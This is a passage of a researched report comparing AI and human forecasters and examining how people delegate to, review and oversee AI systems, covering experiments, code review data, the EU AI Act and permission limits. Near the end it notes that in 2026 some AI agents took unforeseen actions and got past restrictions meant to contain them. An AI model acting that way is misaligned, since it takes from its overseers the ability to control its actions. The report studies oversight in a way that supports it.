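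Results described as "indistinguishable" can still differ. DeepMind's system did worse than the superforecasters, and if the two were equally good, it would fall at least that far behind by luck about one time in seven. This is weak evidence that the superforecasters are better, and it gives little reason to think the two are equally good.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. The institute also warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

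Tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site, have a fresher human standard. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions as AI systems ("bots") and can see each other's forecasts and comments. The organisers then compare the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which they choose using other questions. On a yes/no question, the bots' score is

$$100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}},$$

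where each $p$ is the probability given to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the average for every season with a human team.

| Season | Bots' average score | Probability the bots gave to what happened, relative to the Pros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
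| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, and in summer four did.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. The cup is weaker evidence than the Pro tournaments, because its human entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters and a few questions can decide a season's result.

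### Forecasters who can see the market

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price along with each market question. A system could do quite well by repeating that price, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous post with public code, calculates that repeating the market price would have earned an index of 70.93 in August 2026. Three quarters of the 273 entries on the ForecastBench leaderboard did no better than that. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

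Superforecasters scored 4.67 points above the copying score, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 above it. Of 527 entries, only these two came close to showing a real edge over the market, and neither result survived a correction for the number of tests. Dominus thinks it fair to judge them without the correction because other people had named them beforehand. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, whose reputation predates ForecastBench, but less well for Cassi, which drew attention because it was at the top of the same leaderboard.

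Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which got harder. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) correctly reported that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'.

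*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by developers of forecasting systems, measures how much adding a forecast improves predictions based on the market price. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the price alone and another to the price and the forecast together, then compared the probabilities the two gave to what happened. Adding a language model's forecast raised the probability by about 0.1%, and newer language models did no better than older ones. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised it by about 9%.

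The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in the 2024 round, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The language models were also ordinary and had simple prompts. Systems that do their own research did somewhat better, though the researchers call that result fragile.

Whether AI forecasts match those of a crowd depends on who is in the crowd. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the error (Brier score) of a prediction market. An earlier study had found that models matched a panel of people, but those people were generalists who each answered once with little at stake. Traders choose the questions they know about, react to each other and lose money when they are wrong. By 2026 some of those traders were AI systems, so market forecasts no longer reflected only human judgment.

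### Does averaging still help?

Rank doesn't settle whether people have anything to add, because a less accurate forecaster can still improve a more accurate one. The encompassing test looks for this with a fitted weight, but a plain average shows why it happens. Let $A$ be the AI's average squared error, $H$ the human's, and $D$ the average squared difference between their forecasts. The error of the average of the two forecasts is

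$$\frac{A+H}{2} - \frac{D}{4},$$

which is lower than the AI's own error whenever $D$ is greater than $2(H-A)$. If the AI has a Brier score of 0.080 and the human has 0.090, averaging helps if their forecasts typically differ by more than about 14 percentage points.

If an AI and superforecasters are equally accurate on the same questions, averaging their forecasts improves accuracy whenever they disagree at all. The AI would therefore not be epistemically efficient relative to the superforecasters unless its forecasts were identical to theirs. The gain might be small. With a typical disagreement of 10 points, averaging would reduce a Brier score of 0.080 to 0.0775.

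ForecastBench's data can't confirm this for current systems, because those systems and the 2024 superforecasters answered different questions. Metaculus Pros and bots answer the same questions, so their records could confirm it.

In direct tests, averaging human and AI forecasts has usually improved accuracy. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 improved their accuracy by 17% to 28% after seeing the median forecast of a human crowd, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Alur and colleagues found that their AI system was less accurate than the consensus on heavily traded prediction markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than the consensus alone. Mixing in the market price made their AI's forecasts slightly worse on some questions, where the AI was the stronger forecaster and the price had less to contribute.

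A person who sees the AI's forecast and then adjusts it may do worse than a formula. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot on the prediction market Polymarket in which most people either copied the model's forecast or used the model to justify a guess they had already made. The second group did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with the model and matched or beat the market.

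People may improve an average of AI forecasts mainly because they make different mistakes from the models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so adding another similar model helps little. xAI's Grok 4 contributed more than its accuracy alone would suggest because its forecasts were less like the others'. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about weaker forecasters in general. But adding forecasters that are too weak can make the average worse. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the best ten.

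Alur and colleagues and *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* tested models from 2025 or earlier. Averaging in superforecasters' predictions could probably still improve the forecasts of the best late-2026 systems a little, but this is inferred from the arithmetic of averaging forecasters of nearly equal accuracy, not from a direct test.

### Questions where AI forecasters have more to prove

Tournament questions have to resolve within months, which leaves out much of what people want to know. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard questions and discusses several other kinds. One is the conditional forecast, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on these. The institute's experts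 still thought AI was behind top superforecasters, though they had no new measurements.

Forecasts of AI progress come closest to having a known bias. According to Astral Codex Ten, the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. Anyone who always called these forecasts too low would have had a good record, but the misses aren't independent, since one surprise about how fast AI improves would produce all of them. Prompting an AI to assume fast progress doesn't correct this bias well, because the AI just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

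Nobody can yet score an AI's long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, it estimated a 7% chance. That forecast may be excellent, but nobody can score it until 2040.

People can also supply facts that an AI can't reach. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that AI agents can't always read web pages that people can. But Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for one question, which few human forecasters could do. The forecaster thinks that AI agents, like people, are sometimes overconfident and sometimes miss connections.

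### Weather

Human forecasters have been correcting computers' weather forecasts for decades. Traditional models use physics to repeatedly calculate how conditions in each of many boxes of the atmosphere will change over the next few minutes. Machine-learned models learn from decades of past weather how conditions at one time lead to conditions some hours later.

In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its machine-learned weather model, GraphCast, beat the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. Since February 2025, the centre has run its own machine-learned model alongside its physics-based one.

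In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and others found that a physics-based forecast predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and other machine-learned models. The machine-learned models predicted too few records and underestimated temperatures during record heat.

Forecasts that are too low on record-hot days may not have a directional error. Nobody can know beforehand which days will set records, and even an efficient forecast will on average be too low on days chosen because they turned out exceptionally hot. A forecast that averages over many possible outcomes will also vary less than the weather, so it will contain fewer records. To prove a directional error, researchers would have to choose days in advance, for example those on which the model predicts a temperature within a degree of the record, and show that the true temperature was on average higher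 than predicted.

The best evidence on what people add is older. In 2014 David Novak and others published a long-term evaluation of forecasts by staff at the US Weather Prediction Center. In forecasting an inch or more of rain the next day, the staff did 20–40% better than two American models and 5–15% better than the European one. When they changed the computer's temperature forecast by at least 8°F, they generally improved it by a large amount.

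The staff in Novak's study did not beat the best computer forecasts available at about that time, which combined many model runs, corrected their known biases and added local detail. So part of what looked like human skill was a correction that a program could also make. The study predates today's machine-learned models, so it can't show whether forecasters still improve on them. A person may still have an advantage with a storm that is already forming on radar or a valley that the model's grid is too coarse to include. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, whether a person or a program makes them.

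### Business demand

Companies forecast sales to decide how much to make and stock. Typically a statistical program produces a forecast and a planner adjusts it. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and others examined more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. At three of them, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average.

Large adjustments tended to help more, and small ones often made forecasts worse. A planner who makes a large change usually has a reason that isn't in the program's data, such as a promotion or a lost customer, while small changes are more often tinkering. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. An observer could therefore have improved the combined forecast by ignoring small adjustments and shrinking upward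 ones.

A later field experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested merchants' overrides of an automated tool at a car-parts retailer. The overrides lowered profits by almost 6% overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on established and declining ones. This fits the idea that people help where past data are a poor guide.

There is much less evidence on language models. *Humans vs Large Language Models* (2023) compared people's sales forecasts with those of five chatbots. ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2 made significantly larger percentage errors than people, while GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing were about as accurate as people. All five chatbots are long out of date, and the study compared separate forecasts, so it can't show whether a planner's adjustments improve an AI forecast.

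### The next word

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so this may be the task where they have the greatest advantage over people. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that they now predict text much better than human readers. People read predictable words faster, and for years better language models were also better at predicting reading times. Since about 2022 that relationship has reversed. Words are more predictable to the newest models than to readers.

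Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words of English by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. A model is therefore more likely than a person to predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". It also has access to every earlier word in a text. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to 100%, while people often fail to predict them.

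Most of this evidence compares models with average readers, who weren't trying to correct the models' probabilities. A fair test of whether people can improve on the models' forecasts would show them those probabilities and pay them for making them more accurate. They would probably fail on most text, because few people can tell whether a word should get a probability of 3% or 4%, let alone for thousands of possible words.

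People who know something the model doesn't could still beat it on particular words. Suppose a woman reads a 500-word letter from her brother, in which he mentions his dog by name. She gives the name a 90% chance and the model gives it 0.1%. The usual summary of a model's performance is its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. Correcting that one word multiplies the model's perplexity on the letter by

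$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.9}\right)^{1/500} \approx 0.986,$$

a reduction of about 1.4%. The model isn't efficient relative to her, but she can hardly improve its average. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time and proposed it as a way to follow progress in AI, which measures how models compare with each other and not what readers could add.

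### Where people can still add something

Chess and Go engines are the usual comparison, because no unaided human can expect to win a match against the best of them. But in 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the Go program KataGo by exploiting a weakness that another program had found, so a superhuman system can still have weaknesses that an amateur can exploit.

| Domain | Who is more accurate | Does a human adjustment add anything? | Strength of the evidence |
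| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World events within months | The best AI systems and top human forecasters are about level | Probably a little, through averaging | Good on accuracy, thin on averaging with 2026 systems |
| Conditional and long-range questions | Probably top humans on conditional questions, unknown on long-range ones | Probably on conditional questions | Weak, mostly expert opinion |
| Weather | Machine-learned models on most measures, physics-based ones on record extremes | Large changes helped older models, but forecasters didn't beat the best corrected forecasts | Strong on the models, out of date on people |
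| Business demand | Varies by company and product | Large adjustments often help, while small or upward ones often don't | Strong for statistical forecasts, very weak for language models |
| Next word | Language models | Probably only when the person has information the model lacks | Good but indirect on accuracy, no direct test of corrections |
| Chess and Go | Engines | Rarely, unless the person knows a specific weakness | Strong |

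## How should people delegate to and check a system whose failures they cannot foresee?

At work, people have to decide whether to give an AI a task and how carefully to check the result, usually with only a rough idea of where it fails. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues report the best-known experiment on this decision. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

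About half of the consultants were given an 18-step task in which they had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The researchers expected GPT-4 to be good at this. According to the 2023 version of the paper, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. Those who had scored below average on an earlier task done without AI improved most.

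The other half of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand, and only details in the interviews corrected it. About 84% chose correctly without AI, compared with about 70% with GPT-4 and about 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts, an average drop of 19 percentage points across the two AI groups. Graders still gave higher marks to the recommendations written with AI, even when they were wrong.

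The researchers designed the second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The result is therefore good evidence that skilled people will follow an AI into a mistake they would have avoided alone, but it doesn't show how often they meet such tasks. The experiment also used GPT-4 as it was in 2023, although the paper did not appear in a journal until March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026).

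### Developers who thought they were faster

Software developers decide many times a day whether to hand something to an AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how well those decisions turn out. The METR researchers recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

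| Who estimated | Change in time when AI is allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A developer who needed 100 minutes without AI would have expected to need 76 with it, but would actually have needed about 119. The true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

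On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the developers could still work by hand if they expected AI to be useless. So their choices about when and how to use it made them slower, on average, than never using it, and they didn't notice even after months of work. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the slowdown to other settings, since these were experts working on large, mature projects with strict quality standards.

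METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, using ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original group took 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, but both estimates are uncertain enough that a slowdown is possible. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

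The first study had some of this problem too. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value AI let them create, rather than how much faster it made them, because people with AI also take on tasks they would otherwise skip.

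The slowdown of early 2025 has probably ended, but feeling faster is still poor evidence of being faster, because the developers felt faster even when they were slower.

### What foresight is worth

A simple model shows when it pays to delegate. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and they always get it right. An AI does it for nothing but is wrong with probability $e$. Checking the AI's answer takes 10 minutes and catches 70% of errors, and the person spends 60 minutes redoing each task where they catch one. An error that nobody catches costs the equivalent of 600 minutes. The average cost in minutes is

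$$600e$$

for delegating without a check,

$$10 + e\,(0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 600) = 10 + 222e$$

for delegating with a check, and 60 for doing the task oneself.

| Error rate | Delegate, no check | Delegate and check | Do it oneself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6 | 12.2 | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 32.2 | 60 |
| 30% | 180 | 76.6 | 60 |

It is best to delegate without checking when the error rate is below 2.6%, to delegate and check when it is between 2.6% and 22.5%, and to do the task oneself when it is above 22.5%.

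Now suppose the AI fails 30% of the time on a tenth of the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest, an average error rate of 3.9%. A person who can't tell which tasks are risky has to treat them all alike, and their best policy is to check everything, at an average cost of 18.7 minutes per task. A person who can identify the risky tenth does those tasks by hand and accepts the rest unchecked, at an average cost of 11.4 minutes. They also let through slightly fewer errors, about 0.9 per 100 tasks compared with 1.2.

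Real foresight is less precise. Suppose a person flags 20 of every 100 tasks, including eight of the ten risky ones. They should check the flagged tasks and accept the others. This averages 15.9 minutes per task, still nearly three minutes less than checking everything.

Better checking can help almost as much as better foresight. If the person had no foresight but their 10-minute check caught every error, the average time would be 12.3 minutes, compared with 11.4 for perfect foresight.

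Foresight is worth more when the stakes are higher. If an undetected error caused a loss of 6,000 minutes, a person without foresight would do better to ignore the AI and do every task by hand, at 60 minutes each. A person who could identify the risky tenth of tasks would do those by hand and check the AI's work on the rest, averaging 31.6 minutes per task.

The number people are least likely to know is the share of errors that their own checks catch. Each error caught saves 540 minutes, so at an error rate of 3.9% a 10-minute check pays for itself only if it catches at least

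$$\frac{10}{540 \times 0.039} \approx 47\%$$

of the errors. Below that, a person is better off accepting everything unchecked.

### Which outputs to check

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 AI outputs, 20 of them wrong, and time to check only 100. A random sample of 100 will contain two of the errors on average, and none about 12% of the time. If people can predict which 100 outputs are most likely to be wrong, and those include 16 of the 20 errors, a reviewer who notices 70% of the errors they read would catch about 11, compared with one or two from the random sample.

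Random checks are still useful for estimating the error rate. An organisation that reads only suspicious outputs can miss that a new version of the model has started failing elsewhere. But small samples give little reassurance. If 3% of outputs are wrong, a random 100 will still contain no errors about one time in twenty. To be equally confident that the rate is below 2.6%, the threshold for unchecked delegation in the earlier example, a reviewer would have to find no errors in about 112 random outputs and be certain of having noticed any that were there.

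A sensible reviewer would therefore spend most of their time on the outputs they suspect and the rest on a random sample.

### Do reviewers notice errors?

Both calculations depend on people noticing errors in the answers they check, and people often don't. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. The evaluators often confused separate qualities, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluent wording and tidy structure, and accepted wrong answers that were well written. The consultants' graders and the participants in Zhou and colleagues' supervision study had similar trouble.

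Reliable machines make this worse, because people stop watching them closely, a habit psychologists call automation complacency. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simulated cockpit while a program monitored the engine gauges. People caught about a third of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when it kept switching between high and low.

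Rare errors are also harder to spot, even for someone looking for them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

Reviewers may check a better model's work less well because they rarely see it make a mistake. Suppose a new version cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, but the reviewer now catches 40% of errors instead of 70%. The share of outputs with an undetected error falls from 3% to 1.2%, a factor of 2.5. It would have fallen by a factor of five if the reviewer had still caught 70%.

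People miss even well-known AI failures that are easy to check. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The story was widely reported, and anybody who had read it could have predicted similar mistakes. Yet by late 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court cases from around the world involving false material generated by AI. In one, a lawsuit about deepfakes, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology submitted an expert statement containing citations that GPT-4o had invented.

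Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, so the problem in these cases was that people didn't check, not that they couldn't foresee or recognize the errors. The collection can't show how common this is, because it includes only errors that somebody caught and leaves out filings in which lawyers checked their citations properly.

### Code review under pressure

Programmers have long checked each other's work through pull requests, in which a developer proposes a change to shared code and a colleague reviews it before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows what happened to this practice at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer.

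The company reached the goal in ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about as many pull requests per month as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

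These figures measure how much review took place, not how many errors reviewers noticed. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment. After the company set its goal, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, so there is no sign that people reviewed them less carefully. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise either. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the reversal rate misses many defects and is weak evidence of whether the code will be easy to maintain.

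Public projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other changes. Humans also formally reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes, typically by about 8 percentage points, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

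### A legal duty to watch

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to

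- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies and unexpected performance,
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under the EU AI Act, if a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

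An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and thinks they can do harm. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and override it when it is right. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives governments an excuse to use flawed algorithms, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the clerk or officer who approved the output instead of on the officials who bought the system.

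Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to present evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it.

One reply is that catching errors is only part of the job. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a person may play in an automated decision, including explaining the decision, treating the people it affects with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. Someone who never spots an error might still do some of these things well. But the paper also criticises lawmakers for requiring a human without specifying which role, and most of Article 14's list concerns finding and correcting errors.

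Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence that human overseers are unreliable, and argues for keeping them but designing oversight around their unreliability. His proposals include limiting overseers' terms, having groups make decisions together, and holding overseers accountable.

The evidence on overrides also varies more than Green's first objection suggests. The judge in Dane County did better than the risk score, while an expert panel in Kenya judged most of the clinical officers' departures from AI advice unjustified. This variation is a good argument for Green's main proposal, since an office can't know without testing whether its overseers' overrides help. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and overseers who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it.

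Testing overseers isn't difficult. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and count how many the screeners report. An office could similarly plant 50 known errors among its AI system's outputs. If the reviewer caught 35, their true detection rate would probably be between about 57% and 83%, above the 47% needed to make checking worthwhile in the earlier example. Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, which may keep reviewers alert.

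### Systems that decline

Users have fewer failures to predict when a model declines tasks it is likely to get wrong. Developers can encourage this through scoring. Adam Kalai and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

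In 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The second model gave almost as many correct answers and about a third as many wrong ones, but it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so users would have had to check those answers. The benefit of declining also depends on how well the model can estimate whether it will be right, and models' written estimates of their confidence have mostly been too high.

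### A second model as reviewer

A second AI can check every output, whereas human reviewers get bored. In 2024 OpenAI described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it had trained to find mistakes in code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than OpenAI's hired reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

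A second reviewer helps most when it misses different errors from the first. If an AI reviewer and a human each catch 70% of errors, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, and 30% do when they miss the same ones. Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question on one leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Running the same model again catches only the errors that vary from run to run. A reviewing model from another developer, or one that can look things up or run the code, is more likely to catch the rest.

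An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the human's work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether developers who used AI for reviewing reported less difficulty with the volume of code, and the results did not support the idea that AI had solved the problem. The researchers caution that developers may turn to AI because they have too much to review. One developer they interviewed used the AI's comments to find places in the code to look at, then decided for himself.

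### Automatic tests

Programmers can also write tests that run the code and compare its results with the correct ones. Tests take almost no effort to rerun, and they don't become less reliable with repetition, as a tired reviewer might. Similar checks work for spreadsheet totals, database entries and citations. A program that looked up each cited case would have caught most of the invented ones before they reached a judge.

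Automatic tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. In 2025 METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the projects in its developer experiment. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. When the researchers read the passing code, they judged that none of it was ready to merge. The usual problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality, which the automatic tests didn't measure. Code that passed therefore probably worked, but a person still had to judge its quality.

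### Limited permissions

The remaining remedy is to limit the harm an error can do, rather than try to find the error. An AI assistant can draft an email for a person to send, work on a copy of a database, or spend no more than a fixed sum. If such limits cut the time lost to an undetected error in the earlier example from 600 minutes to 100, delegating without a check would be best up to an error rate of 36%, instead of 2.6%. The user could then accept all the outputs unchecked, including the risky tenth, and knowing which tasks were risky would not change that decision.

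In 2026, some AI agents took actions that their developers hadn't foreseen and got past restrictions meant to contain them, so it is safer to enforce limits in the surrounding software than to instruct the model to respect them. Constant requests for approval are a weak substitute, because people who approve hundreds of harmless actions are likely to stop reading the requests. Software limits can also reduce the number of requests, which gives people more reason to read each one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that restricting which files and network connections its programming assistant could reach had cut approval requests by 84% in its own use.

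Limits work best for actions that people can undo. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't retrieve a leaked customer list, and a hospital can't take back a wrong dose. Before an action that can't be undone, someone who could do the task themselves needs to check the output, with enough time to do it properly.
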